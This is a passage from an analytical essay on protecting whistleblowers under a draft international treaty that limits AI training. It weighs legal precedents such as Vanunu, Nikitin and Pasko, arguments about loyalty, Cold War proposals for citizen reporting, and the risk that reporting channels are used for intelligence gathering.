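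| Protection: classified information | Covered under Tshwane; weighed in Strasbourg; left to secrecy law by the EU Directive | The Directive's protection probably fails | A secrecy law with an exception for treaty reports |
| Protection: punishment | Severity counts against the state in Strasbourg | A long prison term would help her claim, but only after she had begun to serve it | Protection that takes effect before any arrest |

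## Cases that fit both definitions

So far the engineer has counted racks and reported them without anyone asking her to. Real cases may be messier. Changing the facts of her case one at a time shows which ones would make her a spy, and three prosecutions over nuclear secrets show which ones courts have relied on.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that, besides counting the racks, she copies the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. The count shows the treaty body what the register should have contained. The weights add little to that proof, and sending them gives the recipient the secretly trained model. Under the draft, the treaty body forwards reports to Washington and Beijing, so a second government could end up with a model that the treaty exists to prevent.

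The two disclosures need separate answers, because the count can still be a protected report even if copying the weights is theft or espionage. If only the weights can prove that a banned run took place, she could tell inspectors which servers hold the file, or give them its cryptographic hash, a short string that would let them recognise the file later without holding a copy.

If she reports only the count and someone pays her $200,000 six months later, the money cannot have caused the report unless she expected it. A treaty body could pay her under a published scheme, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report large frauds 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. If a rival's intelligence service pays her, taking the money may be disloyal without making her a spy. Investigators should ask when the service promised the money and what it wanted in return,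 because the payment may also be meant to secure future reports.

Her case would be very different if a foreign service had recruited her a year earlier, told her which doors to look behind and asked her to photograph what she found, even if her report stayed the same word for word. The hall would still be real, so the treaty body should still send inspectors. But her search would have been a foreign state's operation from the start, and every espionage law discussed earlier would cover it. It is hard to say where tasking begins. An inspector who asks her how many racks she saw is taking a statement, but one who asks her to go back and read the serial numbers is directing a source, and the treaty body would then be doing what governments fear from spies.

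Spite matters mainly as a reason to check. If she reports the hall because her manager denied her a promotion, the treaty body should be quicker to suspect exaggeration, but there is little reason for that suspicion once someone else has counted the racks. Spite could also lead her to include her manager's medical history or private messages, which would fall outside a protected report whatever her reasons for sending them.

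In the last variation where she still reports to the treaty body, she bypasses her own country's office for treaty complaints. Whether that matters depends on who is hiding the hall. If a company has concealed it from the government, the national office has every reason to act, and going abroad first looks unnecessary. If the government is hiding it, a complaint to the office would warn the people who could move the chips. The Strasbourg court and the Tshwane Principles excuse people from using a domestic channel they have good reason to distrust, and the draft agreement does not require her to try it. She could lose some protection under other rules by skipping the office, but doing so is weak evidence of spying, since an honest person whose government was hiding the hall would do the same.

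### Telling a rival government

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would protect her even if she told a rival government instead of the treaty body, because it lets a whistleblower report to "a Party" and doesn't specify an office. The person she met at the rival's embassy could be an intelligence officer under diplomatic cover, and the treaty would still forbid her government from punishing her.

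The wording fits the rest of the scheme. Scher and colleagues assume the parties will not trust one another, so they want each to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction and deliberately support independent checks by the United States and China. She may also have good reason to avoid the treaty body. If she is American or Chinese, her own government could probably block the treaty body's response and would receive a copy of her report. An embassy can shelter her, issue travel documents and help her family leave. The treaty body would forward her report to Washington and Beijing anyway, so going straight to one of them might make little difference to who reads it.

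An inspectorate needs to know whether the data hall breaches the treaty. An intelligence service would also like to know who guards the site, how its network is arranged and whether the whistleblower is willing to stay there. The service may gain more from keeping her in place than from exposing the breach, in which case the hall keeps running. At her second meeting, an officer may ask questions that she can answer only by going back to look, and from then on she is following his instructions.

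The wording would also help actual spies. A state could run an agent inside a rival's laboratory for years and, after his arrest, claim that he was a covered whistleblower who had reported to a Party. Any agent who had come across a breach could make the same claim. Governments could fairly complain that the clause legalises some espionage, and they might refuse to sign the treaty or ignore the clause when it mattered. People who had gone only to the treaty body would then lose protection too.

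The case against the wording is stronger, except where the accused state can block the treaty body. A narrower clause could keep that exception by sending reporters to the treaty body first and letting them approach another member state only if they were in immediate danger or the treaty body had not responded within a few days. The deadline would have to be short because the hall could finish a large training run within days. The member state would receive the report through a named treaty office, which would have to forward it and could not ask the reporter to collect more. This clause is inferred from the problems above and goes beyond what Scher and colleagues wrote.

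### Vanunu: a newspaper as recipient

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre at Dimona from 1976. In his last two years there, he used night shifts to enter departments that were closed to him and photograph documents, according to a 2004 Israeli Supreme Court ruling on restrictions placed on him after prison. He resigned in late 1985, left Israel, and the next year in London gave the Sunday Times his photographs and a detailed account. The newspaper concluded from them that Israel might have up to 200 nuclear weapons, which would have ranked it sixth among the nuclear powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction*.

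A Jerusalem court convicted Vanunu in March 1988 of aiding the enemy in war and of collecting and providing secret information with the aim of harming state security, and sentenced him to 18 years. His lawyer argued on appeal that telling a newspaper could not be espionage or treason because Vanunu had passed nothing to the enemy, according to JTA's *High Court Rejects Vanunu's Appeal, Will Decide on Publishing Decision*. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

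Vanunu's trial took place behind closed doors, so the outcome is a better guide than the reasoning. The deciding element appears to have been his intention to harm the state's security, which the courts found even though he had gone to the press. JTA's *Vanunu Sentenced to 18 Years for Treason, Espionage* reports that the defence asked for a lighter sentence because he had acted from ideology and not for money, and that the judges answered that ideological motives do not excuse a crime.

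Vanunu was not a treaty whistleblower. Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its weapons did not breach that treaty, and he did not report to an inspectorate. He later considered testifying to one, and the 2004 ruling shows how a court might treat that idea. The judges quoted letters he wrote in prison, including two from December 2000. In one, he said he would be willing to work for foreign espionage agencies. In the other, he hoped to travel to "the International Agency in Vienna" and testify about Israel's nuclear secrets. The judges cited both as evidence that he still meant to disclose secrets, and did not treat testimony to inspectors as any more legitimate than work for a foreign service.

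The judges also relied on notebooks in which he had reconstructed the centre's installations and processes from memory. Experts told them in a closed hearing that the notebooks held secrets he had apparently not given the newspaper. The ruling upheld orders that barred him from leaving Israel, entering embassies or having contact with foreigners. The court was still refusing to lift the bans on travel and foreign contact in December 2019, according to The Jewish Press (2019). Amnesty International, which considers him a prisoner of conscience, says he spent 11 of his 18 years in prison in solitary confinement.

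How people judge Vanunu depends partly on which country's secrets he exposed. Outlook India's *For Whom the Bells Toll*, an opinion column, describes a hypothetical Iranian technician who flees to Europe with proof of a bomb programme and becomes a hero in the West for doing what Vanunu did. An international rule would have to treat both men the same way, which is a reason to base it on what they disclosed and how, rather than on which country's rival benefited.

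### Nikitin: acquitted because the information was not lawfully secret

Alexander Nikitin's record looked much more like a spy's than the engineer's does. He had been a senior inspector of nuclear safety for the Russian military and left the service in 1992. In early 1995 he signed a $1,200 contract with Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, to write parts of a report on radioactive pollution from Russia's Northern Fleet.

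According to the indictment, which the trial court summarised in the verdict Bellona published as *Nikitin case* (2000), Nikitin entered a naval academy that August with an officer's card he should have returned, and an acquaintance there gave him secret and top-secret books. He allegedly copied out notes on accidents aboard some twenty nuclear submarines and used them in the report. The indictment also noted that a researcher who introduced him to Bellona had once served in American intelligence.

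Prosecutors charged Nikitin with treason in the form of espionage and with disclosing state secrets. Customs officers seized more than 1,500 copies of the report in October 1996, and the security service held him until that December, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fact Sheet Nikitin Case* (1998).

The St Petersburg City Court acquitted Nikitin on 29 December 1999. Russia's constitution required a federal law to list what counted as a state secret, and no valid list existed when he did his work. The military's experts had relied on two secret defence ministry decrees, one dated almost a year after he finished. The court found that much of the material was already in print, some of it in the naval reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships*, which the experts had refused to examine. It also cited a provision that barred officials from classifying information about the state of the environment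 or about accidents that endanger public health.

On 17 April 2000 Russia's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal (translated in Bellona's *Supreme Court verdict*, 2000). The court also reasoned that the criminal code in force in 1995 punished passing state secrets to a foreign state, and Bellona was only a foreign organisation.

The courts therefore acquitted Nikitin mainly because the information was not lawfully secret and so could not support either charge. The recipient's identity was a further reason to acquit him of treason. The courts never had to decide whether the contract, the old card or the acquaintance with an intelligence background made him a spy, so the acquittal does not prove that such facts are harmless.

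How far the ruling would protect someone today is uncertain. Gauslaa (2000), writing for Bellona, argued that Nikitin would have won even under the later law because officials still could not classify ecological information. Bellona was a party to the affair, and the argument is only half convincing. The defence based on who received the information had already disappeared, because the criminal code that took effect in 1997 covers foreign organisations. The Strasbourg court later read the trial verdict as based on timing, and noted that the trial judges seemed to accept that prosecutions had a sufficient legal basis from 30 November 1995, when the president approved a list of secrets. The engineer could not count on the ecological exception either, because an undeclared data hall is neither an accident nor pollution.

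His acquittal also came too late to spare him much. Bellona (2000) reported that the case ended in September 2000, almost five years after the investigation began. The verdict that cleared him ordered the destruction of the 1,553 confiscated copies of the report.

### Pasko: convicted on notes he never handed over

Grigory Pasko, a serving naval officer, wrote for the Russian Pacific Fleet's newspaper. He filmed the fleet dumping liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan, and the footage caused an international outcry when the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed it, according to NewsWatch's *European court rejects complaint by Russian environmental journalist* (2009). He was convicted and sent to a prison colony, but for something other than the filming.

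The security service arrested Pasko in November 1997 and accused him of collecting, keeping or passing on ten items of secret information for two Japanese nationals. The items included a list of submarine accidents, reports on decommissioned nuclear submarines and a map of a military site, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pasko v. Russia* (2009). A military court first convicted him only of abuse of power, because prosecutors had not proved that he passed secrets to foreigners. Russia's Supreme Court sent the case back.

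At the second trial, in December 2001, government experts said that seven of the ten items contained state secrets. The judges accepted this for only one, the handwritten notes Pasko had made at a closed meeting about naval exercises. The notes named sensitive units, including military intelligence units, and described how electronic warfare units protected secret data. The judges noted that the accident list and the map were publicly available, and acquitted him on everything except the notes. For those, they convicted him of treason through espionage and sentenced him to four years, below the normal minimum of twelve.

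Pasko had never given the notes to anyone. The judges inferred his intent to do so from his relationship with a Japanese journalist, who they found had regularly paid him for requested information. In some of five telephone calls recorded between June and September 1997, the journalist had asked about the exercises. Pasko said he had kept the notes for his own newspaper. According to Bellona, his defence argued that his editor had introduced the two men and that the journalist's interest in the exercises was only abstract.

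In 2009 the Strasbourg court ruled six to one that Russia had not violated Pasko's freedom of expression. It accepted that the published law and the president's list made the offence foreseeable, that a serving officer owes a duty of discretion, and that disclosing the notes could have caused considerable damage to national security. It also counted the short sentence in Russia's favour. The judges stressed that Russia had convicted him as an officer, not as a journalist, and found no sign that it had punished him for his articles.

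Voorhoof (2010), in *European Court of Human Rights*, called the case highly controversial, and a statement quoted by NewsWatch accused the judges of appearing to endorse a cover-up of the fleet's pollution. But the notes described exercises and did not expose any dumping. The judges did not apply the whistleblower criteria they had set out in Guja the year before, and the notes contained no evidence of wrongdoing that would have called for them. The stronger objection is that the security service went looking for secrets only after Pasko had embarrassed the navy. The judgment does not fully answer this, because a finding that he committed an offence does not establish why the service investigated him.

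The engineer's case depended on the content of her information and her intention. If she kept a notebook listing the racks on one page and the names of the site's guard units on the next, a prosecutor could build a case on the second page before she had sent anything to anyone.

### Which facts separate reporters from spies

No court has ranked the questions that matter in these cases, so the order below is an inference from their outcomes. It is tentative because two of the three cases come from Russia at a time when its law on state secrets was unsettled, and none involved a report to a treaty body.

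The content of the disclosure should count most. The St Petersburg court cleared Nikitin because his information was not lawfully secret, and the military court separated Pasko's public information from his notes on the exercises. The Strasbourg court relied on the damage those notes could have done. The Tshwane Principles come closest to a rule for the engineer, since they protect someone who goes public only if she reveals no more than necessary. But the Russian courts considered whether the information was secret, not whether it was evidence of a breach, and the engineer's count of racks might well be lawfully secret in her country. It is a further inference that the count should be protected because it shows a breach and that the model weights should not, and a treaty would have to say so expressly.

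Prior tasking comes next, because it concerns what a person did before she had anything to report. Britain's foreign power condition gives this question the clearest legal support, and the requests from the Japanese journalist helped convict Pasko. But tasking is also easy to allege. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011), the order detaining the arms-control researcher Igor Sutyagin in 1999 claimed that he had gathered military information and passed it to a foreign organisation for money. The European Court later found that the court that convicted him had not been independent and impartial. An accusation of tasking should therefore count only if prosecutors can produce evidence of instructions, such as messages or recorded calls, before a court that could acquit.

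The recipient also matters, but its legal effect depends on the wording of each law. Russia's Supreme Court treated the recipient as a separate ground for clearing Nikitin of treason, while Vanunu's judges convicted him even though he had gone to a newspaper. Who counts as a lawful recipient is the easiest question for a treaty to settle in advance, because members can name the treaty body as one in their criminal codes.

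Motive is a poor test for deciding whether someone who fits both definitions should be treated as a whistleblower or a spy. The Tshwane Principles and the EU Directive disregard motive if the person had reasonable grounds for the report, and Vanunu's judges refused to reduce his sentence because of a political motive. The European Court of Human Rights is the main authority on the other side, and it still considers good faith. But a motive test encourages governments to attack the person's character. The 2004 ruling on Vanunu mentioned his "extremist-leftist" politics, his place on a list of planned layoffs and his change of religion, none of which bears on whether his photographs were genuine.

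No court or author in these cases states that payment is irrelevant, so giving it little weight also rests on inference. Nikitin had a paid contract and was legally innocent. The Russian judges mentioned the payments to Pasko as part of his relationship with the journalist, but the Strasbourg judges did not mention them in their own reasoning. Money promised before someone starts collecting information can be good evidence of tasking, while money that arrives after an unsolicited report is evidence only that someone valued the report.

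## Is it disloyal to report one's own country to a treaty body?

Even if a court cleared the engineer of espionage, many of her compatriots might still call her a traitor. They would mean that she had broken faith with her country, whatever the statutes say. Their argument has three premises:

- Citizens owe loyalty to their state.
- Reporting the state's secret breach to a treaty body helps a rival.
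- Helping a rival against one's own state is betrayal.

If all of these are true, the engineer is a traitor even though the hall exists and the treaty forbids it.

### Why the charge has force

A whistleblower's state protects her, pays her and has trusted her with access to a secret site. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test of loyalty is arguably whether a person stays committed when doing so puts her at a disadvantage. A citizen who stays loyal only while she approves of the government's conduct would fail that test.

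The engineer also does not know why her government hid the hall. Its spies may have found that the rival is hiding three halls of its own. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), a book about state secrecy, the political theorist Rahul Sagar raises the problem that an official who discloses secrets on her own authority may know only some of the relevant facts, and that no voter chose her to weigh the public interest.

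Besides embarrassing the government, her report could give a foreign air force a target, the building where her colleagues work. Under Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member state with credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence may sabotage the work, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. The draft calls such steps a last resort and normally expects sanctions first, but it makes an exception for emergencies. A hall that could finish a banned training run in days might look like an emergency.

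Open societies would also produce more reports than closed ones. In an open society an insider can consult a lawyer, talk to a journalist or leave the country. In a closed one she may go to prison and her family may suffer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open country and a closed rival each hide ten halls, with a hundred staff in each hall. Each worker has a 2 per cent chance of reporting in the open country and a 0.1 per cent chance in the closed one. If they all decide independently, the treaty body would hear about roughly nine of the open country's halls and one of the closed country's. Both governments broke the same promise, but only the open country would lose most of its secret programme. A patriot there could reasonably object that the duty to report puts the side whose citizens are free to speak at a disadvantage.

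### What a citizen is loyal to

Much of the philosophical debate about whistleblowing and loyalty concerns companies. Ronald Duska took the most radical position, that nobody can owe loyalty to a company. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, identified two premises behind it, that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and that employment is not such a relationship. According to an Oxford University Press textbook summary, Duska thinks the only conflict is between what the whistleblower owes society and what she owes herself when she expects reprisals. His argument may free the engineer from loyalty to the site's managers, but not from loyalty to her country, because states conscript people and send them to die, which meets his condition for loyalty.

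The philosopher Robert Larmer argued in 1992 that whistleblowing is compatible with loyalty to an employer, because loyalty means acting in someone's best interests and doing wrong is in nobody's best interests. Several business ethicists have called the conflict merely apparent, as Varelius (2009) noted in *Is Whistle-blowing Compatible with Employee Loyalty?* By Larmer's argument, the engineer who reports her country is like a friend who takes away a drunk man's car keys. But a government has its own view of the national interest, and voters may have elected it to act on that view. The engineer would be replacing their judgement with her own, which is what Sagar objects to.

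Under the idea of rational loyalty, reporting one's own country can be loyal. Vandekerckhove and Commers (2004), in *Whistle Blowing and Rational Loyalty*, argue that employees owe loyalty to an organisation's explicit mission, goals, values and code of conduct, and that the organisation must in return set up a way to blow the whistle. A state's nearest equivalents are its constitution, its laws and the treaties it has ratified. On this view, the engineer is loyal to what her country publicly promised, and the officials who hid the hall are disloyal.

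However, secrecy laws are public commitments too. Rational loyalty does not determine which commitment comes first when a treaty obliges the state to declare the hall and a statute forbids the engineer to mention it. Legislators could settle this by exempting treaty reports from the secrecy law. Uys (2008), in *Rational loyalty and whistleblowing*, similarly recommends that South African organisations treat whistleblowing as authorised disclosure. An exemption might also change how people see the treaty body. Andrade (2015), in *Reconceptualising Whistleblowing in a Complex World*, describes a common view that telling outsiders is disloyal in a way that telling insiders is not. Foreigners would staff the treaty body, but the engineer's own state would have agreed to create it and to send it the register.

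The engineer's best reply is that her country ratified the treaty. In many democracies the legislature debates and approves major treaties, whereas only a small circle of officials approved the hall. If those officials thought the treaty had become dangerous, they could have argued in public for leaving it. The engineer is upholding a decision her country made openly against one that part of its government made in secret. Even Sagar accepts some unauthorised disclosures, if they reveal serious abuse, rest on clear evidence, avoid disproportionate danger to the public and go no further than necessary. He also expects whistleblowers to identify themselves, which the draft's anonymous channels would not require.

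This reply is weaker where the state did not freely consent. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 under threat of invasion. In 1931 its highest court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. He had published an article about the air force that Germany was secretly building in breach of the treaty. The court's doctrine allowed citizens to press for obedience to the law only through domestic bodies, not by reporting to foreign governments. Germany's Federal Court of Justice described this doctrine in 1992 when it refused to reopen the case.

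An AI treaty could have the same weakness in some countries. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join willingly but would use economic sanctions if stronger pressure proved necessary. A citizen of a country that signed to escape sanctions would find it harder to argue that her compatriots had chosen the treaty. Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971) cites a study of treaties between the world wars, which found that states often violated agreements imposed on them and mostly kept those they had negotiated.

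### Whether the report helps a rival

Under the treaty, the engineer's state promised to declare its chips, and other states accepted limits on their own chips in return. If she reports only the number of chips, the rival learns what her state should already have put in the register.

Her own country may gain as well. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares states that cannot check on each other to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Verification makes deals possible that both sides want, so a state generally benefits from making its own promises checkable. A country whose engineers can report breaches is easier to believe. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that the openness needed to prove compliance may leave a state less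 secure.

None of this answers the worry about an attack. If a foreign government bombs the hall because of her report, the report has plainly helped a rival, and Article XII does not require inspectors to visit before an attack. Adding that requirement would make the objection much weaker. Whether she would be disloyal also depends on what the hall is for. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee, in *Punishing Disloyalty?* (2012), describes crimes of disloyalty as efforts that directly undermine the core resources a country needs to protect itself or advance its interests by force. A hall that trains models for the military might be such a resource, but a commercial project that officials chose to overlook probably would not be.

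### Whether helping a rival is always betrayal

Cécile Fabre, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Morality of Treason* (2020) that giving one's country's secrets to foreigners can be permissible and sometimes even a duty. In her wider work on espionage, she justifies such acts as ways to prevent violations of fundamental rights. On this view, whether the engineer is justified depends largely on how dangerous the hall is. If secret training could produce a system that kills people everywhere, her compatriots are among the potential victims and she is protecting them. Someone who thinks that danger is fanciful will find little support for the engineer in Fabre's argument and will have to judge her by the promise her country made.

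Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project to build the first atomic bomb, admitted that reporting one's country carries "the taint of disloyalty" in *Societal Verification* (1993), a chapter in a book on eliminating nuclear weapons. But he argued that loyalties grow outward from the family to the profession and the nation, and that loyalty to the larger group takes precedence because it gives everyone more security. Since nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, he thought people now need a loyalty to mankind, as an extension of patriotism. *Conflicting Loyalties* (2025) similarly suggests that whistleblowers may feel torn between two loyalties rather than between loyalty and fairness.

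Rotblat's own examples show the weakness of appealing to loyalty to mankind. He listed the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, Vanunu, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953, as people whom states had punished for putting humanity first. Julius Rosenberg ran a network of agents for Soviet intelligence. A spy can be as sincerely loyal to mankind as a whistleblower, and mankind has no parliament or court to decide which of them is right about what that loyalty requires. Loyalty to a ratified treaty is much narrower, but people can look up the treaty's terms.

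### Making the report a duty

It would be harder to accuse the engineer of betrayal if her country's own law required her to report. Disarmament writers proposed such laws in the late 1950s. Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum on the subject at the research organisation RAND in 1956, and RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described the general approach as looking for violations in people instead of in places.

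*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study, describes "inspection by the people", under which citizens of every member state would have an explicit duty to report violations to the inspectorate. The inspectors would have radio and television time to explain that a breach was a crime against humanity, and they would protect informants, in some cases by helping them move abroad. Seymour Melman estimated that devastating a large country would take 200 to 400 missiles, which would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour to build. A cheating government would therefore need thousands of accomplices, and a few informants among them would be enough to expose it.

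Other writers made more detailed proposals, many of which Rotblat later collected. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised United Nations Charter that required anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. It also barred nations from penalising people for doing so. Bohn wanted governments to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum.

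Interest faded along with hopes for general disarmament. After the Cold War, Rotblat revived the idea for a treaty that would abolish nuclear weapons. He used the term "societal verification" for checks that involve the whole community, not just technical experts. He thought a legal duty to report would remove the stigma of informing. He also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. He believed they could do this without appearing to spy on each other, which seems optimistic.

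Lawyers, scientists and physicians wrote the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica submitted to the UN in 1997. It would require individuals to report violations and give those who do a right to protection. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted in 2017, does neither. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect people who report but not oblige them to.

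A duty to report would give the engineer a good answer to neighbours who called her disloyal, but it might not make her more likely to act. Portnoy expected people who faced contradictory government policies to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the breach. A duty would also make frightened technicians who kept quiet into criminals. A treaty could get most of the moral benefit from a clearly stated right to report, if each government publicly told its citizens that using it was not disloyal.

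### What people said in 1958

Melman wanted to know whether people would accept the duty, and the sociologist William Evan organised a poll in six countries to find out. Gallup's American institute and its affiliates interviewed people in five of them from 7 to 13 March 1958, and the newspaper Yomiuri ran the poll in Japan later that month. Interviewers asked 3,629 people three questions:

- Would they favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear weapons or missiles?
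- If it existed, should it be each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them?
- If they knew that someone in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would they report it to the organisation's local office?

The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspections | Favoured a duty to report | Would report it themselves |
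|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal, and it generally did, except in the United States. Americans who opposed inspections often said that the Russians could not be trusted. Those who would report a violation talked mostly about obeying the law, which suggests that they saw reporting as good citizenship. Evan also questioned two groups in New York. Of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 84 per cent said they would report, as did 59 per cent of 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation.

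The poll is much weaker evidence about someone in the engineer's position. Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many respondents took "someone" to include their own government, and turning in a private bomb-maker is no more disloyal than turning in a smuggler. Evan conceded that opinions on such a novel, hypothetical question might be weakly held and might not predict what people would do. Some samples were also unrepresentative, since 43 per cent of the Japanese respondents were college graduates and the Indian sample included few women.

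Melman and Rotblat both emphasized that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But the poll included only 51 scientists and engineers and 3,578 other people, pooled across countries with very different averages. If most of the 51 were American, the gap would nearly disappear, because 80 per cent of all Americans said they would report. According to Portnoy, a Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support for the idea, but Evan's pollsters could not reach the Soviet Union or its allies.

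### Open and closed countries

Melman doubted that inspection by the people would work in the Soviet bloc, where dissent was dangerous and the government treated politics as its own business. He wrote that unless that changed, verification there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors. Portnoy saw no reason to think Soviet scientists were less willing to inform than Western ones, and cited two writers who expected an autocracy to produce more informants than a democracy. But he admitted that nobody could protect an informant there from informal repression, even if the secrecy laws changed. When a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev in September 1960 whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, he said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time, but he risked nothing by saying so because he was not being asked to sign a treaty.

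Rotblat thought the treaty itself would put pressure on closed states. A dictatorship that refused to join would show that it wanted the bomb, and would face sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier. This pressure might work on a small state such as Iraq, his example, but an AI treaty would have to bind China and the United States, which other countries cannot easily isolate.

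A better answer is to rely less on insiders where people cannot speak freely. Portnoy proposed this for a ban on missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The main assurance of Soviet compliance would come from a ban on testing the missiles, which the United States could verify from outside. The main assurance of American compliance would come from the openness of American society, and citizens' reports would supplement both. An AI treaty could similarly put more resident inspectors and chip monitors in countries that produce no reports. The closed state would complain of unequal treatment. Scher and colleagues already allow different methods for different chip clusters, and they concede that this could make the agreement look unfair.

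Even without such a balance, an open state mainly loses what it gained by cheating if the reports about it are accurate and limited. It also loses the option of cheating secretly in case its rival does the same. The draft offers lawful alternatives to a state that suspects another of cheating. It can notify the other state of its concern, and that state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The suspecting state can also ask for a challenge inspection, though either the United States or China could probably use its seat on the Executive Council to block one on its own territory.

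The unequal burden is therefore a strong reason for an open country to refuse a treaty that depends on insiders and gives it no reliable right to inspect its rival. It is a weaker reason to condemn the engineer, because her legislators knew how open their society was when they ratified the treaty, and she did not choose its terms. Her choice would be hardest if she had solid evidence that the rival was hiding halls too. If she stayed silent, the two sides would remain level, but both would be running programmes that the treaty exists to prevent. Whether that is better than leaving only the rival's programme running depends on whether she fears the rival more than the technology.

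### Paying people who report

Paying people to report their own country makes the charge of betrayal more plausible, because the popular image of a traitor is someone who sells his country. Early disarmament writers still favoured rewards. Clark and Sohn's text required the UN General Assembly to make rules for granting them, and Bohn approved of financial and other rewards. Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of a million dollars, worth more than ten million today. The accused government would pay it and would get the money back if the information proved false.

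Rotblat doubted that whistleblowers should be paid more than their expenses. He thought reporting should come from a deeply felt moral obligation and that larger rewards might encourage false reports. Portnoy could not see how a reward would reach an informant whose own government was hostile. Scher and colleagues worry that rewards may look like paying citizens to defect, but suggest elsewhere that states could offer whistleblowers financial incentives.

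Who pays matters as much as the amount. Szilard's scheme has the advantage that no rival's money reaches the informant, but a government that considers her a traitor is unlikely to pay her unless the treaty body can force it to. A fund that all members paid into would be easier to run. It could pay fixed, published sums, the same whichever country had cheated, and only after inspectors had confirmed the breach.

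The least objectionable payment would replace what the engineer had lost. If she has to flee, she loses her salary, pension and probably her career, and her family may lose their home. Covering those losses is closer to paying Rotblat's expenses than to awarding a prize, and would be harder to call a bribe. Her government could still point out that its rivals were among the fund's largest contributors.

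## How a reporting channel could be used to gather intelligence

The engineer's government would distrust the office that takes her report as much as any fund that rewarded her. Even if she and every other reporter were honest, foreign states could use the office to collect secrets in four ways:

- Reporters could send more than the evidence of a breach.
- The treaty body's follow-up questions could become tasking.
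- A foreign service could break into the treaty body, or the treaty body could pass on what it holds.
- A rival could recruit sources while pretending to run the channel.

The best-documented cases of intelligence gathering involve inspectors and their equipment. Much less evidence exists about offices that take reports from insiders, so assessments of the risks there are partly inference.

### Sending too much, and asking for more

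An insider rarely knows what a foreign analyst would find useful. If an engineer photographs server racks to prove they exist, the picture may also show how the cables run, who makes the cooling equipment and what her colleagues look like. Inspectors don't need these details to visit the data hall.

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, but it does not limit what whistleblowers may send. This gap matters most for breaches of the ban on certain research. The draft encourages people to report work on training methods that need far fewer chips, and the obvious way to prove that a team has found such a method is to describe it. The treaty is meant to keep such descriptions from spreading.

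A treaty body could begin tasking a whistleblower, or directing her to collect information, without intending to. A report with few details may not persuade the Executive Council to approve a challenge inspection, and the easiest way to strengthen it is to ask her for one more, even one she would have to go back and check. There is no known case of a treaty body directing a whistleblower in this way, but a government that intercepted such a question would have good evidence for a spying charge.

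### Antennas in the inspectors' relay stations

The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991. American intelligence benefited from its work in two ways, one that UNSCOM's leaders knew about and one that they apparently did not.

The operation they knew about targeted Iraq's efforts to hide weapons. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners that could pick up the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. Inspectors at first carried the scanners in backpacks. The purpose was within UNSCOM's mandate, but the units hiding the weapons belonged to the same circle that protected Saddam Hussein. According to January 1999 press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, the information had helped Washington choose targets when it bombed Iraq the previous month.

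The other operation, described by Gellman (1999) in the Washington Post, had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi sites, and for three years inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in them that could intercept the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and placed some stations near important military communications sites. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer over how little the engineer disclosed, until Washington recalled the colonel.

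American officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely. They also wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body, which might stop operating. An UNSCOM inspector said his colleagues had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the stations went up, did not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians often dismantled the stations and should have found anything that did not belong. However, the US government had earlier denied placing covert agents on UN teams, and its spokesmen declined to repeat the denial when Gellman asked. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, reported that the UN secretary-general and both of UNSCOM's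 chairmen denied knowing of the operation.

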